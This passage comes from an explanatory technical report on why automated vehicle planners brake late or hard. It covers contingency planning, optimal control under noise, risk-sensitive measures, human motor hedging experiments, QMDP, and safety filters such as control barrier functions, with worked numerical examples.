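Most of the branching planners' failures came from running out of computing time rather than from how they drove, and a single time-out typically ended the run. At an intersection where other vehicles had several possible paths, one branching planner succeeded in 94% of runs and the other in none. The planner without branches probably also benefited from looking only three seconds ahead, since a path that suits every outcome is easier to find over three seconds than over five. Even so, a car that replans ten times a second may gain less from explicit branches than the simulations by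 Peters and colleagues suggest.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

A contingency plan protects only against the outcomes it covers, so adding outcomes helps only if the software predicts the one that happens. In the Tempe crash, none of the paths that Uber's software predicted for Elaine Herzberg before the last 1.5 seconds put her in front of the car, so a contingency plan covering all of them would not have required the car to slow down.

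Engineers can guard against this by adding a broad worst case, as Nyberg and colleagues did when they allowed for any hidden vehicle within their model's limits, but this makes the system more cautious. Alsterda and Gerdes note that their method relies on knowing how fast a car door can open. If a hazard can appear instantly, the car has to stay clear of the whole area the hazard might occupy, and the method loses most of its advantage over worst-case planning.

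Some researchers use language models to recognise situations outside the list. In a system that Zheng and colleagues describe, a fast check flags an unusual scene and a slower model then chooses a response, while a branching planner keeps the fallback manoeuvres available. A shared first move suits this system because the slower model's answer is expected within a roughly known time. But Zheng and colleagues find that methods for unfamiliar scenes rest mainly on testing or statistical arguments, without the formal guarantees available for physical hazards.

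### Computing cost and the state of the evidence

The number of possible combinations of intentions grows quickly with traffic. If each road user has two possible intentions, four road users produce 16 combinations and ten produce 1,024. A planner can save time by dropping unlikely combinations, but it may drop the one that matters.

For a single hazard, the extra computing time is manageable. The contingency controller in the ice test averaged 11 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary one, and both fitted within the 20-millisecond step. With two pedestrians, Lechardoy and colleagues' planner averaged 0.46 seconds for each 0.2-second step, much faster than the single-branch version, which took 1.72 seconds. With four other vehicles, it typically took 2.14 seconds. Both times were too slow for driving a real car. Zheng and colleagues report that some recent planners need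 only tens of milliseconds in dense traffic with hidden areas, including on real vehicles, because they split the problem into parts that a computer can solve in parallel.

Learned planners may avoid some of this work. In *CoPlanner*, Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2025) train a model to generate several futures that begin with the same short segment. The software then scores each of the car's possible paths across all those futures, because picking the likeliest future first, they say, leads to late braking. They report better safety and comfort than earlier planners on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving. However, the time at which the futures branch is fixed, and each future gets equal weight, however unlikely it is.

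The ice and car-door tests are the strongest physical evidence, but each involved only one hazard, which the researchers had specified in advance. The evidence on branching times comes from simulation. In Peters and colleagues' tests, the simulated pedestrians chose their paths using the same kind of model that the planner used to predict them, and their intentions were always on the planner's list. Real pedestrians are less predictable, so the failure rates of under 1% are probably lower than they would be with real people.

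Zheng and colleagues want developers to report how often a car carries out the emergency plans it prepares, to help distinguish sensible preparation from excessive caution. But a low rate does not by itself show excessive caution, because real hazards are rare and even an ideal planner will leave nearly all its emergency plans unused. The time and comfort lost during the shared first move are a better measure of excessive caution.

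## When does optimal control favour delay?

A contingency plan postpones a choice because an engineer has built separate branches into it. Delay can also emerge without anyone designing it in, because in optimal control, the study of how to steer a system at the lowest expected cost, the best policy is sometimes to put off a choice. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) gives a simple example.

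### A particle and two slits

A particle travels at a steady speed towards a wall with two narrow slits, one at x = 1 and the other at x = −1. Random noise pushes it sideways, and a controller can steer against the noise. Hitting the wall is infinitely costly, and the cost of steering grows with the square of the sideways velocity u that the controller adds. Write T for the time left before the wall and ν for the strength of the noise. The best control is then

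u = (1/T)(tanh(x/(νT)) − x)

The tanh term, which lies between −1 and 1, is the average position of the two slits, weighted by how likely the noise alone is to carry the particle to each. The controller steers towards that average at the speed needed to reach it on time.

Suppose ν is 1 and the particle is at x = 0.2, slightly nearer the right-hand slit. With T = 2, the weights are 55% and 45%, so the average is 0.1 and the controller steers gently back towards the middle. With T = 0.5, the weights are 69% and 31%, so the average is 0.38 and the controller steers towards the right-hand slit.

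| Time left | Control at x = 0.2 | Position it steers towards if held at that time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | +0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | +1.86 | 1.00 |

Close to the middle, tanh(x/(νT)) is nearly x/(νT), so the control is roughly (x/T)(1/(νT) − 1). This points towards the middle when the remaining time T is greater than 1/ν and away from it when T is less. Halving the noise ν therefore makes the control start pushing away from the middle with twice as much time remaining. With no noise, it steers towards the nearer slit from the start; at x = 0.2 and T = 2, for example, the control is +0.4.

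Even while it delays the choice, the controller works to hold the particle near the middle. It puts off steering towards one slit until the switch, because the noise might undo that effort or make it unnecessary.

Kappen's longer paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), illustrates the same idea with a drunken spider that can get home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. Far from the lake, the spider has little reason to pick a route, since its swaying may take it towards either. Noise also affects which route is best. In the simulation, a nearly sober spider takes the shorter route over the bridge, while a very drunk one should go around the lake because it would almost certainly fall off the bridge. Kappen warns that in other problems the best control could switch between waiting and committing several times.

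### Delay when the motion is predictable

The noise in the slit problem acts on the particle's own movement and sometimes carries it to a slit without any control effort. Noise doesn't help a car in this way, because the car moves roughly where its controller sends it. The main uncertainty in driving is about what other people will do.

*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) shows that delay can still be optimal in that case. The controller starts halfway between two rewards. One is worth exactly 1, and the controller has to estimate the value of the other from three noisy readings taken at set times. Moving takes effort and waiting takes time, but the motion has no randomness.

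Delay was most common when the two rewards were hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting was small. In one example, if the second reading raises the estimate to 1.90, the controller goes straight to the uncertain reward and collects it before the third reading. If the estimate falls to 0.85, the controller starts moving towards the known reward but waits for the third reading before collecting it. If the estimate stays at 1.10, the controller remains uncommitted, even though it has time to reach either reward before the third reading.

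However, further readings eventually stop being worth the wait. In another example, the penalty is 0.05 for waiting for a reading and at most about 0.025 for going to collect a reward. Another reading can't be worthwhile once its greatest possible benefit is below the difference, which is also about 0.025. That benefit falls from 0.14 after the first reading to 0.024 after the eighth, so the controller can ignore any later readings. This proof rules out waiting forever, but it works only when waiting for a reading has a larger penalty than going to collect a reward.

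Wang and colleagues also let the readings improve as the controller approached the uncertain reward. It was then sometimes best to move towards the option that currently looked worse, to get better readings. Engström and colleagues' simulated car similarly drifted left to see behind a double-parked vehicle.

Deferred-decision trajectory optimisation makes delay an explicit goal. *HALO* (2023), a landing planner for autonomous aircraft, uses it to keep several landing sites within reach for as long as possible, provided the path to each is at most a set amount worse than the direct route.

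### When the middle is a bad place to wait

In the slit problem, the middle is a good position for the particle early on, but by the end the particle must have moved aside to avoid hitting the wall straight ahead. A car approaching an obstacle in its lane has the same problem. Steering left and steering right may both avoid the obstacle, but averaging the two would make the car hit it.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and has to move 2 m to either side to avoid an obstacle. With a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, this takes 1.5 seconds, or 22.5 m of road, ignoring the need to straighten up afterwards. The car can safely stay in the middle of its lane at 60 m from the obstacle, but it has to pick a side by 22.5 m. Slowing to 10 m/s first lets it delay that choice until it is 15 m away, and it could still stop instead, which would take 12.1 m.

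An intermediate speed is usually useful because each small reduction shortens the stopping distance, but in some cases it causes a collision. Suppose a junction begins 20 m ahead of the car and ends 28 m ahead, and another vehicle will occupy it from 2 to 3 seconds from now. At 15 m/s the car clears the junction after 1.9 seconds, and if it brakes at 7 m/s² it stops before the junction. If it averages 10 m/s, it is in the junction from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds and hits the other vehicle. Steering slightly away from a hazard can also be useful when the hazard is only on one side, as when Alsterda and Gerdes's car moved 11 cm away from a door that might open.

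*Model predictive path integral control*, a planning method that grew out of Kappen's work, generates many random variations on its current plan and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. This can unintentionally combine plans that pass an obstacle on the left with plans that pass it on the right. Honda (2025) warns in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* that the result can steer a vehicle directly into the obstacle.

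*Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2026) reports simulations of a car among several obstacles. The standard planner tended to keep heading for an obstacle when the car could pass on either side, and it rejected 56% of its sampled paths. A planner that tracked two separate groups of paths rejected 51%. When both planners refined their plan five times before each move, both rejected 46%, so the extra computing removed the difference. These percentages are rates of rejected paths rather than collisions.

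The standard planner could also commit too early. In another run, both planners at first favoured passing an obstacle on the right. When the obstacle grew, the planner with two groups switched to the left, but the standard one did not.

Waiting too long is also dangerous. Honda notes that this kind of planner eventually settles on one side, but perhaps too slowly when time is short, and suggests making it pick a side explicitly. A planner also needs to avoid changing sides repeatedly. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes one that keeps its previous side unless the other scores better on its objective function by a set margin.

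### How the cost of acting shapes the response

The slit controller's response is graded because its steering cost is quadratic. A different steering cost can produce an all-or-nothing response to the same risk.

Suppose that braking at b m/s² reduces the expected future cost by G·b. If the braking itself adds an immediate cost of ½b², the total is lowest at b = G, so the car brakes harder as G grows. If the immediate cost is k·b instead, each extra unit of braking adds the same amount, so the car should not brake at all when G is below k and should brake as hard as it can when G is above k. Both results follow from the general equation in Kappen's longer paper, in which the controller minimises the immediate cost of an action plus its effect on future cost.

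The table assumes that G is 40 times the probability of a hazard, k is 4, and the car can brake at up to 7 m/s².

| Chance of a hazard | Braking if the cost is ½b² | Braking if the cost is 4b |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 m/s² | None |
| 8% | 3.2 m/s² | None |
| 12% | 4.8 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| 20% | 7 m/s² | 7 m/s² |

Both cars have the same belief and estimate the same benefit from braking, but the first shows graded caution while the second acts only at a threshold. An observer could not conclude from the second car's behaviour that it had ignored the early evidence.

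Which cost is more realistic depends on what the designer is trying to avoid. Lost time is roughly proportional to the speed given up, which favours all-or-nothing commands, but discomfort and the danger of being hit from behind rise faster, which favours graded ones. Any response may also carry a fixed cost, such as disturbing a passenger. With a fixed cost of 2 added to the quadratic case, the car does nothing until the chance of a hazard reaches 5%. It then brakes at 2 m/s², and harder as the chance rises.

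A controller with linear costs can reach a moderate speed using all-or-nothing commands, although with a jolt. For example, braking at 7 m/s² for 0.2 seconds reduces speed by 1.4 m/s, as does braking at 2 m/s² for 0.7 seconds.

### Three ways to give bad outcomes more weight

So far, the controllers have minimised average cost. *Risk-sensitive control* gives bad outcomes more weight than that, and there are several ways to do it. In the following example, a collision costs 100 and a car passing a van has three options:

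- Hold its speed, with no delay and a 1% chance of a collision.
- Ease off, with a delay costing 1 and a 0.2% chance of a collision.
- Slow right down, with a delay costing 3 and no chance of a collision.

An *exponential cost* replaces the average of the cost C with

(1/θ) · log E[exp(θC)]

where E means the expected value and a positive θ makes the controller risk-averse. When θ is small, this is close to the average cost plus θ/2 times the variance, so the controller pays extra for unpredictability.

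*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For the worst fraction 1 − α, it is the smallest value, over all z, of

z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/(1 − α)

A *chance constraint* keeps the average cost as the objective but rules out options that are too likely to fail:

minimise E[C] subject to P(collision) ≤ δ

| Measure | Hold speed | Ease off | Slow right down | Best option |
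|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Hold speed |
| Exponential cost, θ = 0.02 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 | Ease off |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Slow right down |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.5% | Not allowed | 1.2 | 3.0 | Ease off |

The preferred action depends on the risk measure's settings as well as its type. With θ = 0.05, the exponential cost also favours slowing right down, while CVaR over the worst 20% of cases favours easing off.

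Unlike CVaR, the chance constraint ignores how bad a collision is. If a collision cost 1,000 instead of 100, the CVaR of holding speed would rise from 20 to 200, but the chance constraint would still rule out the same option. A designer would also need to set the constraint's limit for a whole trip or a longer period, because a limit of 0.5% for each van would allow a 39% chance of at least one collision over 100 vans.

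*Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen, 2010) shows that when the final cost grows with the square of the distance from a target, a large enough θ makes the expected exponential cost infinite. The controller then cannot use this objective to choose between actions.

### Does risk aversion change the moment of commitment?

One might expect a risk-averse controller to pick a slit earlier. In fact, van den Broek and colleagues found that it steers more strongly but commits at the same time. With ν and the weight on steering cost both equal to 1, the best control is

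u = (1/(1 − θ)) · (1/T)(tanh(x/T) − x)

Setting θ to 0.5 doubles the control at every moment. At x = 0.2, it changes from −0.05 to −0.10 when T is 2, and from +0.36 to +0.72 when T is 0.5. The switch still comes at T = 1. Risk aversion changes the weight the controller gives to reaching a slit, but equally for both slits, so the balance between them stays the same.

The same holds when the targets offer a limited reward and when the controller must avoid two threats instead, although with threats the order is reversed. Early on, the controller moves outwards to get clear of both. If it is still between them later, it stays in the middle because trying to pass one would be too risky.

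The result does not generalise far beyond such symmetrical cases. Suppose that going through the left-hand slit adds 1 more to the total cost than going through the right-hand one, and the particle is at x = −0.4 with T = 0.5. The same theory gives a risk-neutral control of +0.22, towards the right-hand slit, which has the lower cost. With θ = 0.5 it gives −0.40, towards the left-hand slit, which is nearer, so risk aversion changes which slit the control favours.

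Driving is rarely symmetrical, because an empty pavement and a hidden pedestrian differ in how likely they are and how serious a wrong guess would be. A carmaker that gives collisions more weight should therefore expect its cars to brake earlier as well as harder. The theory also assumes quadratic steering costs, noise that acts in the same directions as the control, and an exponential measure of risk. A chance constraint could bring the commitment forward by ruling out further waiting.

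Even with a single target, risk aversion moves effort earlier. If the particle is at distance 1 from the target, the final cost is half the squared distance, and the other constants are 1, the best control is 1/(1 + T(1 − θ)), where T is the time remaining and θ is the degree of risk aversion. Raising θ from 0 to 0.5 increases the control by 50% when T is 2 but by only 20% when T is 0.5.

Van den Broek and colleagues placed a target right next to a threat and ran 1,000 simulations at each of four settings of θ. The more risk-averse controllers had fewer runs with very high costs, but their extra caution raised their most common cost.

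### Where people aim when the target is uncertain

People also have to start moving before they know exactly where to go. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) asked volunteers to move a hand from a central point through a target, starting on the last of four tones. In 30% of trials, the target jumped to a new position shortly before the movement began.

When the new target was 45° from the old one, the direction people first moved in depended on how much time they had to react. One typical volunteer aimed at the old target with less than 0.2 seconds, at the new one with more than 0.35 seconds, and between the two with intermediate times. When the targets were 135° apart, the same volunteer switched abruptly from the old target to the new one at about 0.35 seconds. Across the group, the change was consistently more abrupt when the targets were farther apart.

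The wider angle might simply have made it harder to blend two movements. To test this, Haith and colleagues kept the targets 45° apart and put a virtual barrier between them. People again switched more abruptly, which suggests they aimed for the middle only when doing so was useful. This explanation also fits the obstacle example, where the car has no safe path through the middle.

In Kappen's explanation, people aim for the middle and let random errors in their movement decide which target they hit. Haith and colleagues rejected this because the errors would have to be implausibly large, and they modelled changing beliefs about the target instead. Their model predicted that people would fully adjust to large jumps sooner than to small ones, but the observed times were similar. They improved the fit by increasing the penalty for missing the original target, a change they acknowledge making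 after seeing the data.

*Motor planning under uncertainty* raises the more basic objection that the target jumped early enough that people probably knew where it was by the time they moved. If so, they aimed between the targets because they had only partly corrected their plan, not because they were hedging.

A later experiment avoids this problem. In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Wong and Haith (2017) showed people two possible targets and revealed the correct one only after their hand had started to move. They asked for slow movements in some trials and fast ones in others.

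| Speed early in the reach | Success when aiming between | Success when aiming at one target | How often people aimed between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 m/s | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 m/s | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

Aiming at one target is a guess that succeeds a little less than half the time at either speed. Aiming between the targets works only if enough time is left to turn towards the right one. People mostly chose whichever approach worked better at their speed, and the pattern was the same in a second experiment that gave them less time to look at the targets beforehand.

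This is good evidence that people hedge when hedging helps. The success rates are a less reliable measure of how much it helps, because people chose for themselves where to aim, and some never aimed between the targets. The comparison suggests that a middle course is more useful for a car at lower speeds, when there is more time to correct it.

*Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* found that people who were more willing to take risks tended to hedge more often by aiming between the targets. Hedging is therefore not necessarily a sign of caution. It takes more effort and can still miss, so it may appeal most to people who care a lot about the reward.

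Many people prefer to wait when a wrong early move would set them back a lot. In one experiment in *Predictive use of environmental regularities requires action relevance*, participants could learn where an obstacle was likely to appear, yet many did not move to either side until they saw it. Moving early to the correct side saved little distance, while moving early to the wrong side made the route much longer. Swerving early in a car can have the same drawback.

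## Is late, hard action chosen or a by-product of planner design?

A car that holds its speed and then brakes hard may be doing what its designers wanted, either because they feared false alarms, as Uber's engineers did, or because they penalized braking in a way that makes light braking pointless. But a car can also drive this way because someone simplified a calculation to make it run fast enough, without deciding when the car should start to brake. Common simplifications with this effect are to plan for the most likely forecast, to assume that uncertainty will soon disappear, and to leave safety to a filter that acts only at the last moment.

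### Planning for the likeliest forecast

Prediction software usually produces several possible paths for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each. Many planners keep only the most likely path, a form of certainty equivalence. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as widely adopted because it is simple and quick to compute. Its examples include the planner Baidu published in 2018 for its Apollo driving system.

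Suppose a planner considers two forecasts for a vehicle in the next lane, that it cuts in or that it stays where it is, and plans only for the likelier one. If the chance of a cut-in is 30%, the planner drives as if a cut-in were impossible. It does the same at 49%, but at 51% it responds in full. The 50% threshold results from keeping only the likelier forecast, without anyone having to choose it. It is the right threshold only if a needless response is as bad as a missed hazard. In the earlier example, where a missed hazard was 1,000 times as bad as a needless response, the right threshold was about 0.1%.

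The effective threshold can be higher still when the software splits one hazard into several forecasts. If the software gives a 40% chance to the vehicle staying in its lane and 20% each to an early, a late and an abrupt cut-in, the planner still assumes the vehicle will stay, although the total chance of a cut-in is 60%.

Replanning many times a second, the usual defence of such planners, shortens the delay after the ranking changes, but it can't make the ranking change sooner. If new evidence arrives every half second and each piece doubles the odds of a cut-in, the probability rises from 30% to 46% to 63% in one second. The planner first responds at 63%, so the car holds its speed for that second. In the earlier motorway example, braking 0.9 seconds sooner was enough to prevent a collision.

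Averaging the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. If the neighbouring vehicle has a 30% chance of moving 3.5 m sideways and a 70% chance of not moving, the average forecast has it moving about 1 m. With a side gap of 1.6 m, that forecast contains no collision, so the planner keeps its speed. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), which presents a learned model for predicting how a scene will develop, notes that the average path may run between the real possibilities and be unlikely itself. The same trained model can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on whether the planner uses its average or its full set of probabilities. Improving the prediction software could bring little benefit if the planner discards most of the output.

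Bouzidi and colleagues tested in simulation how much this matters. They ran a single-forecast planner and a contingency planner, both using the same prediction software, on 50 recorded scenes in which another road user's path conflicted with the car's.

| Prediction software | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| Six learned models | 10–16% | 2–8% |
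| Simple extrapolation of current motion | 18% | 4% |
| Perfect knowledge of what the others will do | 12% | 2% |

The contingency planner was clearly safer, and it drove about 1 m/s slower on average. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the gap between the planners was at least as large in the bottom row, where perfect knowledge leaves only one forecast and nothing to discard, as it was with the learned models. Much of the difference must therefore come from something else in their design, such as how strictly each keeps its distance. The single-forecast planner also had slightly lower average jerk, so its driving was not rougher overall.

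The test gives better evidence of another weakness in single-forecast planners. When two forecasts are about equally likely, small changes in the evidence can keep changing which one ranks first, and the planner switches between two different plans. The single-forecast planner's driving scores were lowest with the two prediction models whose output changed most from one moment to the next. The contingency planner was much less sensitive to these changes because it had planned for both forecasts.

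An engineer can also keep the most likely forecast and add protection against the other possibilities, as Nyberg and colleagues do in the planner that slowed early for the crest of a hill.

### Assuming the answer is one step away

A planner can take every possibility into account and still wait too long. QMDP, a popular shortcut for solving POMDPs, first works out the best action for each state as if the system could always see the true state. That easier problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It then averages over the current belief:

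Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, and Q_MDP(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then acting with full knowledge of the state. The formula accounts for uncertainty about the current state but assumes it will be gone by the next step.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a hazard, and hitting it carries a penalty of 50. Easing off now carries a penalty of 1 and makes the car safe either way. If the car waits, its last chance is to brake firmly at the next step, for a penalty of 4. The car will learn whether there is a hazard only after two steps, when it is too late to act.

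QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will be resolved at the next step, so the car will brake firmly only if the hazard is real. It therefore calculates an expected penalty of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for waiting, which is less than the penalty of 1 for easing off immediately, and the car waits. At the next step, the chance of a hazard is still 20%. Not braking then has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the car brakes firmly, with a penalty of 4. An exact planner would have accounted for the continuing uncertainty, calculated a penalty of 4 for waiting, and eased off at once.

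| Chance of a hazard | Exact planning | Expected cost | QMDP | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never brakes | 0.5 | Never brakes | 0.5 |
| 5% | Eases off at once | 1 | Waits, then doesn't brake | 2.5 |
| 20% | Eases off at once | 1 | Waits, then brakes firmly | 4 |
| 30% | Eases off at once | 1 | Eases off at once | 1 |

In this example, exact planning eases off once the chance of a hazard exceeds 2%, and QMDP only once it exceeds 25%. Both use the same belief and costs, so QMDP's higher threshold comes entirely from its false assumption about when the evidence will arrive.

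QMDP's choice to wait would be optimal if the next step were certain to reveal the true state. If the next step reveals it only with probability q, waiting has an expected cost of 4 − 3.2q, which is below 1 only when q is above about 94%.

Lauri and colleagues point out that QMDP gives an upper bound on the reward a system can achieve, so it is always at least as optimistic as exact planning. They consider it poorly suited to tasks in which the system has to take actions specifically to gather information, because QMDP assumes that the information is about to arrive whatever the system does.

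Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, accept that QMDP never chooses an action in order to learn something, but argue that a car crossing a junction doesn't need to, since its view improves as it moves towards its goal. In their simulations, QMDP was enough to make the car robust to sensor errors and blocked views. However, a separate check also removed any action whose estimated chance of a safe crossing was too low, so the result doesn't show that QMDP would be enough by itself.

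The reply is reasonable, but it answers only the objection about seeking information. In the worked example, the car learns the truth without having to seek it, but one step later than QMDP assumes, and this delay is enough to make it brake hard.

The harm done by the assumption depends on the length of a step. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the carmaker Li Auto with two-second steps. Each possible first action has to do reasonably well for two seconds in all 64 futures that the planner samples. This is much less optimistic than expecting an answer within a fraction of a second. But the planner's nine actions are all choices of path, such as changing lane or moving a metre to one side. A standard car-following model sets the speed, so this stage of planning has no separate option of slowing down as a precaution.

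A later stage probably makes up for some of this. It samples dangerous behaviour by other road users more often than it would really occur, scores each complete trajectory against several of the sampled futures, and corrects the scores for the oversampling. A trajectory that works only if the car guesses the future correctly will tend to score badly.

The planner takes 9 to 14 milliseconds per decision, while HyP-DESPOT, which plans without the QMDP assumption, took 259. On nuPlan, the faster planner had slightly better collision scores: 99.4 against 98.7 in ordinary scenes, and 96.8 against 96.3 in hard ones. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that QMDP preserves safety, but their planner also searched about 155 times as many possibilities per millisecond, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the assumption. It does show that a fast planner with a wrong assumption can match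 or beat a slow one without it, so an engineer with fixed computing power may sensibly choose the fast one.

Jin and colleagues say the assumption is their planner's main limitation. They defend it by arguing that prediction software usually fixes the set of possible futures before planning begins, and that the car still learns from later observations. They found that adding a reward for reducing uncertainty restored some of the missing behaviour. With this reward, the planner scored 16.8 on a standard exploration puzzle, compared with 13.4 for a well-known POMDP solver.

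QMDP doesn't always make a car act late. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, used it to set the speed of a simulated car approaching a crossing hidden by a parked vehicle. Under a simpler rule, which reduced speed according to how much of the road was out of sight, the car slowed, sped up again and narrowly missed a hidden pedestrian. The QMDP car instead slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the parked vehicle, because its steering planner planned over a shorter distance at lower speeds and could no longer find a way around.

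Much of the caution comes from the numbers in the model. The car started with equal probabilities for every state, which put the chance of a pedestrian at 50%. The model also penalized it for exceeding 6 m/s whenever it could not see a pedestrian. A high enough probability of a pedestrian or an immediate penalty for speed can outweigh QMDP's tendency to wait, just as the car in the worked example eases off at 30%.

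### Filters that wait for the last safe moment

Some designers build the main planner for progress and comfort, and rely on a safety filter to prevent collisions. The filter then determines whether the car brakes late.

Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. The gap is d, the hardest possible braking is a, and for simplicity the brakes act without delay. The margin

s = d − v²/(2a)

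is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully now and stopped. A *least-restrictive filter* does nothing while s is positive and brakes fully when s reaches zero. At 15 m/s, with a = 7 m/s², it does nothing until the gap is 16 m.

A *control barrier function* is a measure of safety that the controller may not let fall too quickly. If s plays that role, the rule is that it may shrink by at most γs per second, where γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, and a small one only slowly. When the car brakes at a rate b, the margin shrinks by v(1 − b/a) metres per second, so the rule requires

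b ≥ a(1 − γs/v)

With γ = 0.5, the right-hand side becomes positive when s falls to 30 m, which at 15 m/s means a gap of 46 m. Braking then builds from zero. By the time the gap is 16 m, where the least-restrictive filter would start to brake fully, the car has already slowed to about 9.6 m/s. The table shows the case where the main planner would otherwise hold 15 m/s.

| Filter | Gap when braking starts | Hardest braking |
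|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 46 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| γ = 1 | 31 m | 5.4 m/s² |
| γ = 2 | 24 m | 6.6 m/s² |
| Least-restrictive | 16 m | 7 m/s² |

The same formula can produce gentle early braking or something close to an emergency stop, depending on the constant γ. An engineer who raises γ to keep the filter from interfering with the main planner also makes the car brake later and harder. The drawback of a low γ is that the car starts to slow for an obstacle 46 m away that may have moved by the time the car gets there.

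The margin is easy to write down for a car braking in a straight line. Engineers can compute it for more complicated systems with *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. For every state, this method finds how close the system would come to an obstacle if it steered as well as possible while disturbances, such as wind, were as bad as possible. If this distance is negative, no way of steering can guarantee safety from that state. In the braking example, the method gives exactly s.

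The computation also gives the action that best preserves the margin, which for many systems is always full braking or full steering. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, explain that the resulting controller's only goal is to get as far from danger as possible. The calculation gives gentle action no advantage. When a least-restrictive filter hands control to this controller at the last moment, the lateness is deliberate, because the filter is meant to interfere as little as possible, but the hardness is a by-product of the calculation.

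Borquez and colleagues compare this filter with two smoother ones. The *smooth least-restrictive filter* also acts only once the margin is gone, but it picks the safe action closest to the main planner's action. This helps a vehicle that can stay safe in several ways, for instance by turning slightly or climbing. It doesn't help a car heading straight for an obstacle, because at s = 0 the only safe action is full braking.

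Their *smooth blending filter* limits how fast the margin shrinks, with the same kind of rule as a control barrier function. The parameter γ sets this limit. If the computed margin is accurate, any γ keeps the system safe, so an engineer can tune it for comfort and speed alone. In simulations of a blimp flying between obstacles, a γ of 0.75 produced a winding, inefficient route, while a γ of 4 let the blimp pass fairly close to the obstacles. The team recommends a high value.

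Waiting for the last safe moment leaves no room for error. In the blimp simulations, both least-restrictive filters let the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles, because the computer checked the margin only at intervals and on a coarse grid. The blending filter kept the blimp clear of the obstacles throughout. If the car in the example brakes a tenth of a second late, it starts braking 1.5 m too close and hits the obstacle at 4.6 m/s.

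Heavy computation limits the use of reachability. The blimp model had only four state variables and still needed a grid of 5.6 million points. For a rocket with six state variables, the team trained a neural network to approximate the answer instead.

### Graded by distance, not by belief

The braking formula contains a gap, a speed and two constants, but no probability. A filter with γ = 0.5 slows the car early and smoothly, which resembles graded caution, but it responds in the same way to a pedestrian detected with 99% confidence and to a much less certain one, provided that the software passes both to it as obstacles. If the software passes on only confirmed pedestrians, the filter doesn't respond to the uncertain one at all. The decision about what counts as an obstacle can therefore be all-or-nothing even when the braking is smooth, and making the filter smoother won't make the car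 respond to weak evidence.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, note that standard control barrier functions assume perfect knowledge of the state. Their filter instead works on a belief about how many objects are nearby and where they are. Its chance constraint requires the probability that at least one object is dangerously placed to be at most τ. Under their model of the belief, this is the same as keeping the expected number of dangerously placed objects to at most ln(1/(1 − τ)), or about 0.051 when τ is 5%.

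This takes probability into account, but as a threshold. Suppose a person may be standing at one known spot. If the chance is 4%, the filter lets the car drive as if the spot were empty. At both 20% and 80%, the car must be able to stop. The response is more gradual when the person's position is also uncertain. The filter can then ignore the most dangerous positions as long as their combined probability stays within the threshold, and the more likely it is that a person is present, the fewer positions it can ignore.

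In a test tank, an operator steered an underwater robot while ignoring obstacles, and the filter changed the commands to keep the robot clear of wooden slats and another moving robot. The filter limits risk only at each moment, but *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) extends such filters to limit risk over a whole mission.

### What the designers chose

In most of these cases, engineers knowingly chose a simplification and got late action as a side effect. Only the least-restrictive filter is designed to act late. Bouzidi and colleagues give simplicity and computing speed as the reasons for planning on one forecast, and neither is a reason to brake late. Jin and colleagues adopted QMDP because it splits the problem into parts that a processor can work on at the same time.

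The Tempe car's delay was partly chosen and partly a by-product of the software's design. Uber's engineers decided to suppress emergency braking for a second, but presumably nobody wanted the delay caused when the software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

How to fix such a car depends on why it waits. If the designers chose to wait because of false alarms, they need better sensing or a different trade-off between false alarms and late action. If waiting is a by-product of the planner's design, they can change the planner without giving up anything they wanted, except perhaps some computing time.

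To help identify the cause, a tester could run the same approach to a possible hazard many times, changing only the probability that the car's software assigns to the hazard. The table uses the numbers from the earlier examples.

| Cause of late action | Response as the probability rises from 5% to 40% | What would bring the response forward |
|---|---|---|
| Planning on the likelier of two forecasts | None | Planning for both forecasts |
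| QMDP | Starts easing off at 25% | A realistic estimate of when the evidence will arrive |
| Least-restrictive filter | None until the last safe moment, then full braking | A limit on how fast the margin may shrink |
| Braking cost proportional to braking | Jumps from nothing to full braking at 10% | A cost that rises faster for harder braking |

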